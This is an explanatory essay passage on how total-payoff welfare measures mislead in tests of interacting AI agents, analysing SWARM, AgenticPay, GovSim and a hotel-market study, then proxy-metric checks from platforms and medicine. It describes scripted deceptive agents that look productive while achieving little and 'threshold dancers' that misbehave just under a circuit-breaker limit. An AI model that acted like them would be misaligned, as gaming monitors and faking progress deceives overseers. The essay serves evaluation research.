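The product also partly meets the fourth condition. If an evaluator records one person's gains in cents instead of dollars, every product becomes 100 times larger, but the ranking of outcomes stays the same. In a sum, that person's gains would count 100 times as much. The evaluator therefore doesn't need to know whether a unit of payoff matters equally to both people.

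The result depends heavily on the fallbacks. If the first person could get 4 elsewhere, the highest product comes from giving her 7 and the other person 3, since (7 − 4) × 3 = 9. She also gets 7 if her own fallback stays at zero and she pushes the other person's down to −4. A bargainer can thus gain by making it worse for others to walk away. A platform can do this by hiding posts from people without an account. The evaluator's choice of fallbacks can also change which outcome ranks higher. With fallbacks of zero, payoffs of 6 and 6 beat payoffs of 8 and 4, by 36 to 32. If the first person's fallback is 3 instead, 8 and 4 beat 6 and 6, by 20 to 18.

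Products are also awkward when people can lose or when groups differ in size. If two people end up 2 and 3 below their fallbacks, the product is +6, so the evaluator must first exclude outcomes that leave anyone below their fallback. If a third person with a gain of half a dollar joins two people with gains of 5 dollars each, the product falls from 25 to 12.5. Measured in cents, it rises from 250,000 to 12.5 million. Taking the square root for two people and the cube root for three stops the choice of units from affecting the comparison, but the newcomer then lowers the score, which again gives the evaluator a reason to keep her out.

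No formula for combining payoffs can correct for leaving someone out of the record. In the trade that sent dust over a garden, the buyer and the seller each gained 2, so counting only them gives a total of 4, an average of 2, a minimum of 2 and a product of 4. Including the neighbour's loss of 5 changes the total to −1, the average to −⅓ and the minimum to −5, and the product excludes the trade because it leaves her below her fallback.

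| Formula | What it rewards | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Sum in money | More interactions, and gains to people who can pay | Add interactions whose costs nobody records |
| Weighted sum | Gains to people with high weights | Claim that the benefits go to those people |
| Average | A high payoff per person or interaction | Turn away hard or modest cases |
| Minimum | Gains to the worst-off person | Drop that person from the record, or claim to be the worst off |
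| Nash product | Balanced gains over the fallback | Improve one's own fallback, or worsen someone else's |

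## Total payoff in tests of interacting AI agents

A researcher who ranks groups of AI agents by total payoff gives each agent a role, such as buyer, lender or fisherman, and writes a rule that assigns payoffs to every outcome. The researcher therefore knows exactly what each agent gained, unlike a statistician measuring GDP. But the researcher also decides whose gains and losses the rule covers, and the total grows with the number of agents and rounds. Over ten rounds, four agents earning 5 each per round total 200, while ten agents earning 3 each per round total 300, even though every agent in the larger group did worse.

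Dividing by the number of agents corrects this example, but it isn't always enough. If any two agents can trade, four agents form 6 possible pairs and ten agents form 45, so each member of the larger group has more potential partners. Dividing by the number of rounds can also mislead. If a market collapses after 5 of its 20 planned rounds with a total payoff of 100, the average is 20 per round played but only 5 per round planned, and only the second figure reflects the lost time. Comparing groups with the same number of agents, number of rounds and payoff rules is safer.

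### SWARM's payoff rule

SWARM, short for System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent systems, is the simulated economy behind the earlier thresholds of 1/3 and 0.6. Aiersilan and Savitt built it to study harm that arises when many AI agents interact. One agent proposes an interaction, and another accepts or refuses. If p is the chance that the interaction is beneficial, the two parties' expected surplus in the baseline is S = 3p − 1, and the expected harm to outsiders is E = 2(1 − p). The payoffs are

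proposer = S/2 − transfer − fees − ρE + reputation

partner = S/2 + transfer − fees − ρE + reputation

Here ρ (rho) is the share of the harm E that each party bears. Adding the two payoffs cancels out the transfer, as it would a price, and the harm appears as 2ρE. If ρ is zero, the total leaves out the harm.

Including reputation in the total is questionable. A good reputation may bring an agent more deals, but the total already includes the payoffs from those deals. The weight given to reputation also varies between tests, from 1 in the baseline to 2.5 in a test of collusion.

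SWARM can't observe p directly, so it estimates it from four signals, each between −1 and 1: progress on the task, how little rework was needed, how few objections a checker raised, and how engaged the partner was. Progress has a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each. If x is the weighted sum,

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻²ˣ)

*Toxicity* is the average of 1 − p over all accepted interactions, which is their expected harmfulness. Since x can't exceed 1, p can't exceed 0.88, so even a flawless interaction has a toxicity of 0.12. The scale is therefore somewhat arbitrary, and Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that a real application would have to calibrate it against human judgements. One of their tables lists an average p of 0.098 for adversarial agents, but the formula can't produce a p below 0.12, so there is a mistake in either the table or the published settings.

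The agents in the main experiments follow scripts. Honest agents make good progress on their tasks, and opportunistic ones work less carefully. Deceptive agents appear to do well but achieve little, while adversarial ones try to do as much harm as possible. Others choose cautiously whom they deal with, or change their behaviour to avoid punishment.

A deceptive agent can distort both the total and the toxicity score, because both depend on p. If it makes no progress but gets full marks on the other three signals, x is 0.6 and p is 0.77, so the recorded expected gain for the two parties is 1.31. An honest agent with progress of 0.8 and full marks on the other three signals would have a p of 0.86 and an expected gain of 1.59, which isn't much more.

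### Charging agents for the harm they do

In one experiment, Aiersilan and Savitt raised ρ in steps from 0 to 1 while keeping everything else the same. Toxicity was 0.315 at every step, but the total payoff fell steadily.

| Share ρ that each party pays | Recorded total | Share of the harm in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 262.1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 229.2 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 163.2 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 97.3 | 100% |
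| 0.7 | 31.4 | 140% |
| 1.0 | −67.5 | 200% |

The last column is an inference from the payoff rule, assuming that both parties bear the same share of the harm to outsiders. The totals support this assumption. They fall by about 330 as ρ goes from 0 to 1, so if both parties bear the harm, it is half of that, about 165. At a harm of 2 per failure and a toxicity of 0.315, this implies about 262 accepted interactions. Their expected surplus would be about 276, close to the recorded 262. If only one party bore the harm, there would have to be twice as many interactions, and their surplus would be about 550.

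The total at ρ = 1 is negative because it includes the harm twice, though Aiersilan and Savitt conclude from it that making agents bear all the harm would make the system unsustainable. With the harm counted once, the total is 97 in every row of the table, because the agents behave the same way in each row and only the accounting differs.

The sign changes because the average interaction has a p of 0.685, which is above the true threshold of 0.6 but below the threshold of 5/7 (about 0.71) that comes from counting the harm twice. The average interaction is therefore worthwhile but enters the total as a loss.

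The charge doesn't reduce toxicity because the scripted agents can't respond to it. Agents that could respond would have a good incentive at ρ = 0.5. Each party's expected payoff, excluding fees, transfers and reputation, is then (5p − 3)/2, half the true value of the interaction, so both parties would accept exactly the interactions worth having.

In a companion simulation, agents could adjust how good an interaction had to be before they accepted it. At ρ = 1, this reduced toxicity by 34 per cent and improved the total by 137 per cent. Charging for harm can therefore work when agents adapt. But if the payoffs were the same as in the main experiment, part of the improvement in the total may have come from refusing worthwhile interactions, those with p between 0.6 and 0.71.

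### Why a less honest group can score higher

The SWARM project's web page, *System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent Systems*, reports a "Purity Paradox", in which populations with only 20 per cent honest agents had 55 per cent higher welfare than entirely honest populations. The page describes this as an artefact of how the measure accounts for harm, and says that it disappears when ρ is 0.5 or more. The claim is self-published, and the page gives only the headline figures.

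The payoff rule may explain the cut-off. If both parties pay, the total includes all the harm once ρ reaches 0.5. The page describes ρ of 0.5 or more as full pricing.

Leaving out harm isn't enough to produce the paradox. The recorded surplus per interaction is then 3p − 1, which still falls as p falls. Fees and reputation aside, a less honest group can have a higher total only if it has more interactions. Suppose an honest group has 100 interactions at p = 0.8, and a mixed group has 228 at p = 0.65.

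| Share ρ that each party pays | Honest group | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 217 |
| 0.25 | 120 | 137 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 57 |
| 1 | 60 | −103 |

At ρ = 0, the mixed group scores 55 per cent higher than the honest group, which moves ahead once ρ passes about 0.32. That threshold depends on the numbers used, so it need not be 0.5.

Different kinds of agent can differ this much in how often they act. In another companion experiment, agents running on the language model Llama 3.1 8B made 305 proposals, eight times as many as scripted agents. Their payoffs were almost the same, at 0.544 for the Llama agents and 0.551 for the scripted ones. If those are averages per interaction and partners accepted every proposal, the totals would be about 166 and 21. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that the Llama agents were far better negotiators.

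### The highest total of seven

Aiersilan and Savitt ran seven scenarios five times each. The highest average total payoff, 354.80, came from a group that included *threshold dancers*, agents that misbehave as much as they can without triggering a *circuit breaker*, which suspends an agent when its recent toxicity passes a limit. Aiersilan and Savitt's discussion suggests a limit of about 0.35 for this scenario, but their settings put it at 0.80.

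The threshold dancers' group had a total 96 per cent higher than the baseline group's 181.38, but it had eight agents and the baseline had five. The totals per agent are 44.4 and 36.3, a difference of 22 per cent. Both groups had the same number of rounds and the same payoffs for success and failure, though only the threshold dancers' group paid taxes and faced audits.

Toxicity makes it possible to estimate how much of the remaining lead is real. The average p determines the average surplus per interaction, and dividing the total by this surplus gives the approximate number of interactions. The estimates below leave out fees and reputation, which made little difference in the experiment with ρ but may matter more here.

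| | Baseline | With threshold dancers |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 5 | 8 |
| Recorded total | 181 | 355 |
| Toxicity | 0.300 | 0.353 |
| Estimated surplus per interaction | 1.10 | 0.94 |
| Estimated interactions | 165 | 377 |
| Estimated harm to outsiders | 99 | 266 |
| Estimated true total | 82 | 89 |
| Estimated true total per agent | 16.5 | 11.1 |

On these estimates, the volume effect explains all of the higher total, and the threshold dancers' group is about a third worse per agent once the harm is included. None of the group's five runs met all of the researchers' success criteria, which included a minimum level of activity and a limit on toxicity. According to a caption, the group failed every criterion, but the reported pass rate of zero shows only that no run met all of them. The test exposed the problem because the researchers didn't rely on the total alone.

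Toxicity can't replace the total either, because it is an average over accepted interactions and doesn't reflect how many there were. In a scenario with four adversarial agents, two of them able to adapt to penalties, toxicity was 0.308, close to the baseline's 0.300. But the economy had collapsed, and in the later stages no agents interacted. The total payoff of 110.12, for eight agents, was a better indication of the collapse.

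### Did strict rules do any good?

Aiersilan and Savitt's best-known comparison concerns governance, meaning rules such as taxes, audits and circuit breakers. A group under strict rules had the same toxicity as the baseline, 0.300, but its total welfare was 40 per cent lower, at 108.50. They conclude that strict governance reduced welfare without improving safety.

The strict group differs from the baseline in more than its rules. It has seven agents instead of five, including an extra opportunistic agent and an adversarial one. A success adds 2.5 to the parties' payoff instead of 2, a failure subtracts 1.5 instead of 1, and the harm to outsiders is 3 instead of 2. If the strict rules kept toxicity at the baseline level despite the added adversarial agent, they may have been working well.

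Aiersilan and Savitt also varied one rule at a time, which allows a fairer comparison. The total of 108.50 appears again at the strict settings, so these runs seem to use the same seven agents. The table shows the results for different toxicity limits on the circuit breaker. The last column estimates the true total in the same way as before.

| Toxicity limit | Toxicity | Recorded total | Estimated true total |
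|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.335 | 38 | 5 |
| 0.35 (strict) | 0.300 | 109 | 34 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 144 | 21 |
| 0.65 | 0.327 | 147 | 26 |
| 0.80 | 0.327 | 147 | 26 |

The strict limit of 0.35 gives the lowest toxicity and the highest estimated true total, but it looks like a mistake if judged by the recorded total, which rises 35 per cent when the limit is relaxed to 0.65. With only five runs per setting, the difference between 34 and 26 could be due to chance. Even so, the results don't support the claim that the strict circuit breaker did nothing for safety. A limit of 0.20 seems too strict on every measure.

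Increasing the tax rate from zero to 30 per cent cut the total from 136 to 72, and toxicity rose slightly. Aiersilan and Savitt call this a pure loss. But the payoff rule subtracts the tax from the agents' payoffs without crediting it to anyone, whereas in a real economy someone would receive it. Some of the fall is probably a genuine loss from fewer interactions, and the rest is revenue that belongs in the total.

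### Scores with a fixed maximum

Dividing each total by the highest attainable makes totals comparable. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this in AgenticPay, a set of 160 negotiation tasks for AI agents. Buyers and sellers bargain over goods, meals, taxi rides and flats, and must agree on both the price and other terms, such as delivery time.

Suppose a good is worth 10 to a buyer and costs the seller 6. Fast delivery is worth another 5 to the buyer and costs the seller another 2. The highest joint surplus is (10 − 6) + (5 − 2) = 7. If they agree on slow delivery, they share a surplus of 4 at any price, and the deal scores 4/7, or about 0.57. A deal with fast delivery scores 1, and failing to agree scores 0. An agent can't raise the score by making more deals, because each task counts once and scores at most 1.

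Dividing by the maximum also keeps expensive tasks from dominating the result. Prices in AgenticPay range from about $2 for food to more than $12,000 a month for a flat, so rentals would outweigh everything else in a dollar total. The drawback is that wasting half of a $2 surplus counts as much as wasting half of a $1,000 one. That is reasonable for testing negotiating skill, but not for measuring how much good the agents did.

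Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best of the five models tested, had an average score of 0.54, although its agreed contracts reached 0.67 of the maximum on average. A negotiation scores zero if it runs out of time or if the contract leaves either side worse off than no deal. Only 0.6 per cent of Gemini's negotiations ran out of time, so it seems that about a fifth of its tasks ended in a contract that left at least one side worse off. An evaluator who counted agreements would have recorded those contracts as successes.

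Liu and colleagues use a different measure, GlobalScore, for their main ranking. It gives up to 100 points, with 20 for reaching any valid deal and a small deduction for each extra round of talks. The other 80 depend on the product of the two sides' gains, as in Nash's formula. A deal that gives one side the entire maximum surplus gets only the 20 points. A deal that splits half of the maximum evenly gets 40, even though half of the possible gain is lost. The choice of measure can change the order of close results. GPT-5.4 is slightly ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on GlobalScore, at 35.6 to 34.8, but slightly behind on joint surplus, at 0.41 to 0.43.

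When a market has several buyers and sellers, AgenticPay divides by the surplus of the best possible pair, so agents also lose points for choosing the wrong partner. Magentic Marketplace, an open-source simulation that Bansal and colleagues released in 2025, also has more than two participants. Liu and colleagues, who compare the two, report that it lacks contracts with several terms. If only the price is negotiable, bargaining can't change the surplus of a given trade, and the total depends on who trades with whom. Suppose a customer could buy a repair worth 100 to her from a firm whose cost is 60, or one worth 80 from a firm whose cost is 70. The first produces a surplus of 40 and the second 10, whatever she pays. Counting completed sales would score both as 1. Counting only customers' gains could favor the second, because the price would no longer cancel. If the first repair were priced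 at 95 and the second at 72, she would gain 5 from the first and 8 from the second.

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, adjust for the worst possible outcome as well as the best:

score = (total − worst total) / (best total − worst total)

If totals in a game can range from −40 to 60, a total of 10 scores 0.5. This scaling lets the researchers compare a bank run with fifteen depositors to a debt crisis with eight lenders. They report the score beside the success rate, which for a bank run is how often the bank survived. When depositors had no way to make binding commitments, the average score was 0.215 and the bank survived 23 per cent of the time. When they could form coalitions and promise to leave their money in, the figures were 0.737 and 74 per cent.

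A rescaled total still doesn't show how the agents divide the gains. When the bank, borrower or project founder could pay the others to commit themselves, the others' average payoff, rescaled in the same way, rose from 0.398 to 0.688. The payoff of the bank, borrower or founder hardly changed. Rescaling also requires the researcher to know the best and worst possible totals, which is feasible in a designed game but hardly ever in a real market.

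### Choosing a measure to suit the game

In some games, the total gain is close to what the researcher wants but needs other measures beside it. GovSim (Piatti and colleagues, 2024) puts AI agents in charge of a shared resource such as a fishing ground. The agents decide how much to catch each month for up to twelve months, and the run ends early if the stock collapses. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) uses GovSim's five measures: how long the resource survives, how often it survives to the end, the total gain, how unequal the gains are, and how much the agents overuse the resource.

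Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to 100.

| Strategy | Total gain |
|---|---|
| Catch everything in the first month | 100 |
| Catch 50 every month | 600 |
| Catch 50 for eleven months, then everything | 650 |

The total correctly ranks the second strategy far above the first, because overfishing reduces later catches. But the third strategy scores highest because it empties the lake at the end, when the test no longer counts the consequences. A measure of overuse would reveal this. The length of the test also matters, since the first strategy would win by 100 to 50 in a one-month test.

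Shen and colleagues combine the measures into one score, with most of the weight on survival and avoiding overuse. They used it to test whether agents manage the resource better when their instructions describe the other agents as trustworthy or likeable. In groups of three, wholly positive descriptions did clearly better than wholly negative ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. The researchers also had agents debate factual questions. Some positive descriptions led to more frequent agreement but made the agreed answers less accurate, so counting agreements would have favored those descriptions.

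*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, the study of broken promises, scores its public-goods game by total contributions, which is valid only under certain conditions. Each player starts with 5 tokens, and the organiser multiplies the pot by 1.5. If n players contribute C tokens between them, their total payoff is

5n − C + 1.5C = 5n + 0.5C

For a fixed number of players, contributions and total payoff therefore rank outcomes in the same order if the multiplier is above 1. If the multiplier were 0.8, the total payoff would be 5n − 0.2C, so the contributions measure would rise as the players became poorer.

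The measure also fails when groups differ in size. A group of three players who contribute 5 tokens each and a group of five who contribute 3 each both put in 15 tokens, but the first group ends up with 7.5 tokens per person and the second with 6.5. The study avoids this problem because it uses the measure only to decide whether one player's broken promise helped or harmed that player's own group.

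The same study includes a game about a bar that is fun only when it is less than half full. Everyone there gets 10 if it is, and loses 5 if it isn't, while people who stay at home get nothing. The welfare measure is 1 if no more than half of the group goes and 0 otherwise. With four people, this gives:

| People at the bar | Welfare measure | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
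| 2 | 1 | −10 |
| 3 | 0 | −15 |
| 4 | 0 | −20 |

The measure treats the first three outcomes as equally good, although two people at the bar are miserable and one has a good time. A researcher who used it to compare groups would make serious errors. But it does not distort the study's classification of broken promises in this group of four, because any one person's switch between going and staying falls into the same category under this measure as under total payoff.

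## How to check whether a total tracks welfare

The flaw in the bar game's measure is easy to find because the rules give every payoff and a five-row table covers every outcome. In a market or a workplace, an evaluator has no such table and must look for flaws indirectly. She can split a change in the total into its parts, test the measure on changes that should not raise it, run agents whose effect she knows, compare the total with an outcome recorded separately, or hold a trial in which people and programs push the total as high as they can. The checks take longer in roughly that order, from a few minutes to split a change using existing records to a good trial that can take months.

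### Split the change

The first check separates the effect of volume from the effect of a change in the average. When 200 doubtful interactions follow 100 good ones, the added volume raises the total by 340 and the lower average reduces it by 270, for a net gain of 70.

If the records show which interactions are new, the evaluator can look at the two groups separately. The original hundred still average 1.7, so the whole rise of 70 comes from the 200 new interactions, which average 0.35. She therefore knows to examine the new ones.

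The total can also be split into the number of users and the activity per user. A website's visits may rise by 50% because it has 50% more users or because the same users visit 50% more often. New users chose to join, which is mild evidence that they expected to benefit. Extra visits by existing users are harder to interpret, because people may return to a habit-forming site even if it doesn't benefit them.

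The split uses only recorded figures, so it can't show that the 200 newcomers left outsiders 220 worse off. If outsiders had lost nothing, the recorded figures would have been the same and the extra 70 would have been a real gain. A manager who replaces underrated tasks with overrated ones will also pass this check easily, because the number of tasks stays the same and the average rises.

### Feed it changes that should not raise it

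An evaluator can test the formula itself by changing the data in ways that leave everyone as well off as before or only move money between them. For example, the evaluator could start with the trade in which the buyer's value is 10, the seller's cost is 6 and the price is 8.

| Change | Number of trades | Value of sales | Buyer's gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
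| Round trip: the seller buys the good back at 8 and sells it again at 8 | 3 | 24 | 2 | 4 |
| Split: two trades of half the size | 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Transfer: the price falls to 7 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Ten idle rounds in which nobody trades | 1 | 8 | 2 | 4 |

Only total surplus is the same in every row. A measure that falls is as suspect as one that rises, because people can raise it by making the opposite change. The average surplus per trade, for example, drops from 4 to 2 when one trade becomes two, so a manager could double it by merging pairs of small trades.

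Idle rounds don't distort the measures in the table, but they can inflate the score in a simulation that rewards agents for staying active. If each of ten agents receives 0.1 per round, twenty idle rounds add 20 to the total. If the score is an average, the evaluator should also check that turning away a patient who would have benefited doesn't improve it.

These tests are easy to run because a program can insert thousands of round trips and splits into real records and recompute the total each time. But they mostly catch double counting and padding. The trade that covered a neighbour's garden in dust passes all of them, since none of the changes involves the neighbour. A potential-based bonus also passes the round-trip test by design, but it leaves every fault of the original reward in place. The evaluator can add changes that should lower the total, such as a loss of 5 to a bystander, but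 only for harms she has thought of.

She also has to decide which changes should leave the total unchanged. Someone who gives more weight to the poor will want the total to rise when money moves from a rich household to a poor one.

### Run agents whose effect is known

An evaluator can also write a scripted agent that does a particular kind of good or harm, run it through the whole system, and check whether the total rises or falls as it should. Altered records test only the formula, because they go straight into it. Scripted agents also test the rest of the system, including the instructions, the format of the offers and the rules for deciding whether a deal took place.

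In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, Zhu and Chang (2026) applied this check and several others to their own simulated hotel market after it had produced an encouraging result. One AI agent plays a guest and another plays a hotel. Each guest has hidden values for extras such as breakfast, a quiet room or late checkout, and an outside option, what she would get by going elsewhere. After two rounds of questions, the hotel makes an offer. If a stay is worth 200 to the guest and costs the hotel 120, and her outside option is worth 30, a deal creates 200 − 120 − 30 = 50 in value. At a price of 150, the guest gets 20 of this and the hotel gets 30.

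Zhu and Chang tested whether two marketplace rules would raise the total. One rule stopped the hotel from asking about the guest's budget, urgency and alternatives. The other stopped it from forcing extras into the basic package, so that guests could decline them. They ran the simulation with three sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, measured in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The same 30 invented guests appeared in every condition.

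At first the rules seemed to help at every size. Then Zhu and Chang noticed that the two groups used different offer formats. Without the rules, the hotel had to offer a single bundle for the guest to accept or refuse. With the rules, it offered a basic package plus optional extras, and the program picked the best combination for the guest. If breakfast cost the hotel 12 and a guest valued it at 5, she would either refuse the bundle or get a breakfast that cost 7 more than it was worth to her, while the menu let her skip breakfast. Some of the apparent benefit of the rules could therefore have come from the menu, which a hotel could offer without any rules, so they reran the comparison with the same format for both groups.

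| Model size | Gain in the first version | Gain with one offer format | 95 per cent interval for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | +87.4 | +7.2 | −8.1 to 23.8 |
| 3 billion | +35.0 | −13.9 | −26.2 to −5.2 |
| 14 billion | +28.8 | +23.8 | −1.5 to 56.6 |

The smallest model lost most of its gain, and the middle model's gain became a loss. The largest model kept most of its gain, but the interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, includes zero.

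Most of that last gain of 23.8 came from extra deals, which account for 18.3 of it, or 77 per cent. The share of guests who completed a deal rose from 77 to 90 per cent, and the average value of a completed deal rose from 137.5 to 143.6. In this case the higher volume does increase welfare, because the simulation records the hidden values and costs and the extra deals create surplus for both parties. But with 30 guests, the increase amounts to only about four more deals. Each rule on its own slightly lowered the total, by 3.5 and 8.4, so the gain appeared only when the two were combined, and only in the largest model.

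Zhu and Chang had run each conversation once. They then took the four guests who had appeared to benefit most from the rules in the largest model, with an average gain of 229, and ran each case three more times. The average gain shrank to 37.6, with an interval from −34.2 to 109.3, and for one guest the rules now did harm. This is regressional failure, which occurs because the largest gains in a list are partly luck. About half of the variation in these repeated runs came from differences between conversations run under identical conditions.

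It was also unclear whether the hotel agent was trying to make money. When told to be self-interested, it made an average profit of 57.5. When told more forcefully to seek profit, it asked more prying questions but made only 33.8. These averages cover three guests with two conversations each, so the drop may be due to chance. Still, Zhu and Chang could not claim to have tested their rules on a profit-seeking seller.

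Zhu and Chang therefore wrote two sellers with known behaviour. One always chose the most profitable offer. The other forced guests to take up to two extras that cost more than they were worth. They give the first total and the changes, from which the other totals can be calculated because the two sellers reach the same outcomes once both rules apply.

| Scripted seller | Total without rules | Total with both rules | Change for guests | Change for the hotel |
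|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises profit | 169.1 | 144.6 | +44.0 | −68.5 |
| Forces wasteful extras | 125.9 | 144.6 | +44.0 | −25.3 |

The guests gain 44.0 in both rows, but the total falls by 24.5 in one and rises by 18.7 in the other. The profit-maximising seller takes all of the guests' surplus but includes exactly the extras that are worth more than they cost, so it already achieves the first best and the rules can only reduce the total. An evaluator who looked only at guests would recommend the rules equally in both cases. There may be good reasons to prefer the outcome with more for guests and less overall, but choosing it transfers surplus to guests at the expense of total welfare.

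From this experience Zhu and Chang draw four conditions that a simulation should meet before anyone uses it to judge a policy:

1. *Incentive validity*: agents respond to the goals they are given. A seller under more pressure to make a profit should make more profit.
2. *Protocol isolation*: the groups differ only in the policy under test, and share the same offer format and decision rules.
3. *Stochastic stability*: the effect is larger than the variation between repeated runs. Talking to the same guest three times doesn't produce three guests.
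4. *Complete accounting*: the researcher reports completed deals, buyers' gains, sellers' profits and the total together.

The first version breaks the second condition, so Zhu and Chang call its result invalid. The corrected version meets the second and fourth conditions, but the results on the other two are inconclusive. Zhu and Chang don't conclude that the rules are useless, which would require the same evidence as concluding that the rules work.

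The samples are very small, the models are small by current standards, and the same model plays both sides of each deal. Of the 60 invented guests in the full set, 43 had outside options with negative value, so many would have accepted a fairly poor offer. The accounting condition covers only the buyer and the seller, so a hotel could pass all four conditions even if its guests kept the whole street awake.

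Comparing totals with simple baselines also helps. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) compares AI agents with customers who choose at random among businesses that have the right items, and with customers who choose the cheapest. Agents built on the leading commercial models did better than both, which is more informative than their totals alone.

People playing the same game provide another baseline. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) sets simulated markets beside an experiment that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter ran with human subjects, in which sellers know better than buyers what treatment the buyers need. In a version of the simulation that gave the agents no explicit objective, they traded more often than people in all four settings shown. More trade isn't necessarily better, as the human results make clear:

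| Competing human sellers | Buyers who traded | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| No further safeguard | 73% | 0.13 |
| Sellers have reputations | 85% | 0.14 |
| Buyers can verify the treatment | 88% | 0.34 |

Efficiency is the share of the possible gains that the traders achieved. Reputation and verification increased trade by similar amounts, but only verification made much difference to the traders' gains.

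### Compare it with an independent outcome

The other way to find out whether extra activity helped is to measure what happened to people afterwards. Medical researchers often can't wait to see how long patients live, so they use a *surrogate endpoint*, an earlier measurement that stands in for the outcome, such as the count of certain white blood cells in trials of AIDS drugs.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a demanding condition for surrogates in 1989, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) restates. Once a researcher knows a patient's surrogate and her condition before treatment, learning which treatment she received should reveal nothing more about her outcome. Leaving out the earlier condition for simplicity,

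P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

The surrogate must also predict the outcome, or it would be useless.

Suppose 10 per cent of patients with high blood pressure have a heart attack, compared with 5 per cent of those with normal pressure. A drug brings everyone's pressure down to normal, but it also damages the heart, which adds 7 percentage points to the risk. Based on blood pressure alone, the risk for patients who had high pressure seems to fall from 10 to 5 per cent, but it actually rises to 12. Prentice's condition fails because patients with normal pressure have a 12 per cent risk if they took the drug and a 5 per cent risk if they didn't. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves a measure that goes with better health but makes people's health worse.

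A recorded payoff can fail in the same way. In the model of moreish content, two visits of the same length could be worth very different amounts to the user, depending on how the company lengthened them.

Combining several early measures may capture more of the effect. Susan Athey and colleagues proposed a *surrogate index*, which a shop might build as follows. In old records it finds that customers' satisfaction after a year, on a scale of 0 to 100, is on average

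50 + 10 × orders in the first month − 40 × complaints in the first month

The shop then redesigns its website, which raises orders per customer from 1 to 1.2 and complaints from 0.05 to 0.15. The index falls from 58 to 56, so the shop expects customers to be less satisfied even though they order 20 per cent more.

The method rests on three assumptions. Customers must be assigned to the old or new design at random, or in a way that is as good as random. The early measures must meet Prentice's condition. The link between the early measures and the outcome must be the same in the experiment as in the old records. This last assumption fails if the shop hides its complaints form. If complaints then drop to 0.01, the index rises to 61.6 even though nobody is happier.

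The surest way to validate an index is to wait for the outcome it is meant to predict. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared its index with revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the effects estimated from the index were indistinguishable from those measured from the full 18 months of revenue.

### What platforms have learned from waiting

Online companies run thousands of experiments a year, but most are too short to show long-term effects. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop on this problem, attended by 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most thought that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. In 95 per cent of 200 experiments at Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. The plain short-term version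 of the metric a company cares about is often hard to improve on as a guide to long-term effects.

Reversals do occur, particularly when a company changes the quality of what people see. Facebook removed some of the quality signals from its ranking for a random group of users. The signals against clickbait and pages full of advertising mattered most. After a month these users were more active on most measures and were shown about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. In one experiment, Bing deliberately made its search results worse. People worked harder at rephrasing their searches, then gradually came back less often. Judged by the number of searches, the worse results would probably have looked better at first.

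These companies mostly want to predict business outcomes, such as how many daily users a service will have in six months. Those outcomes aren't the same as welfare. The students who would have paid to be rid of TikTok still used it, so an index could predict their daily use perfectly and still be wrong about whether the platform benefited them.

Past experiments can also make a proxy look better than it is. Suppose a test group happens to contain more people with free time. They will click more this week and visit more next year, whether or not the new feature has any effect. Sigerson and colleagues describe exposing this problem by randomly reshuffling who counts as having received the feature. None of these placebo experiments can have a real effect, but clicks and later visits still rise and fall together across them. One remedy is to split the users in each experiment into two halves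 and compare the effect on clicks in one half with the effect on later visits in the other, because chance differences in one half are unrelated to those in the other.

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, estimate and remove this shared noise with a statistical model. They define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect and the true long-term effect:

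quality = r / √(1 + noise/signal)

Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome, *signal* is how much the true effect on the proxy varies between experiments, and *noise* is the variance of the measurement error within one experiment. The best proxy depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose satisfaction has r = 0.8 but a noise-to-signal ratio of 15, while clicks have r = 0.5 and a ratio of 1.25. Satisfaction then has a quality of 0.8/4 = 0.2 and clicks have 0.5/1.5 = 0.33, so clicks are the better proxy. In an experiment with a hundred times as many people, the noise is a hundred times smaller, and satisfaction is better, with a quality of 0.75 against 0.50 for clicks.

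The study used 307 experiments on a commercial recommendation system to combine three proxies chosen by experts, adjusting the weights to the size of each experiment. In experiments held back for testing, the combination had a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.279 for an earlier method and 0.258 for the best single proxy. This is an improvement, but 0.302 is still a low correlation. Under the study's assumptions, a proxy of that quality matches the direction of the long-term effect about 60 per cent of the time, including the many effects that are close to zero. The method also assumes that the next experiment resembles the earlier ones.

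A proxy can stop predicting the outcome it stands for when a team aims at the proxy itself. One expert at the workshop gave the example of a company that finds that people active on day 7 are usually still active on day 60. If the company then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise, but it will no longer be a good predictor of activity on day 60.

### Checking GDP from space

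Governments have a reason to exaggerate growth, and outsiders can't easily repeat a national survey. But outsiders can check reported growth against satellite records of how much light each place gives off at night. That light tends to increase with economic activity and is hard for a government to fake.

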